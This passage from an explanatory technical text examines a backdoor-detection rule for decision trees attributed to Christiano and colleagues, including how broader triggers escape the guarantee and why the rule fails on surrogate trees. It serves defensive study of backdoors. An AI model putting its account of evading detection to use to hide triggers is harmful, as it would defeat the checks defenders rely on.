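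- Since 2⁻ᵏ is more than δ/s, 2⁻ᵏ\* must be less than ε divided by δ/s. If ε is below δ²/s², this is less than δ/s, and the defender rejects the trigger.

In the example, ε has to be below about 1 in 1.6 million. Suppose the original tree has 16 leaves, each reached by testing four features, and the attacker adds a branch below one of them. For the branch to affect so few inputs, it has to end in a leaf reached by testing at least 21 features, well above the limit of 10.

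A trigger that matches more inputs can escape detection. For example, a trigger that fixes ten features matches 1 in 1,024 random inputs, so the backdoored tree could test only those ten features and send the triggered inputs to a leaf that the defender accepts. The guarantee does not cover this case because the backdoor affects far too many inputs.

The assumption about inputs is also strong. In real data, features vary together, and a leaf's depth may reveal little about how many inputs reach it. Christiano and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that similar defences exist for other functions made of constant regions, perhaps even with less uniform inputs. They also show why looking for unlikely internal behaviour can fail outside trees. Their example is a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth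 of the time.

### Why the rule fails on a surrogate tree

The theorem applies when the deployed model is itself a decision tree. In that case, the leaf that the trigger reaches is part of the mechanism that produces the wrong answer. A surrogate tree has its own leaves, so an input can trigger the backdoor in the black-box model while following an ordinary path through the surrogate.

The rule would be useless with a small surrogate. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves and tests at most six features on a path, so a defender using the limits above would accept every input, whether or not it contained the trigger.

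High fidelity doesn't help detect a rare backdoor, because a surrogate can omit the backdoor and lose almost no fidelity. If the analyst grew the tree very deep, many of its deepest leaves would come from overfitting, and a rule that rejected inputs reaching those leaves would also reject ordinary inputs.

Converting a forest exactly into a single tree would keep the backdoor, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the tree grows. With a million leaves and an error rate of 5%, it covers only backdoors that change fewer than 1 input in 400 trillion.
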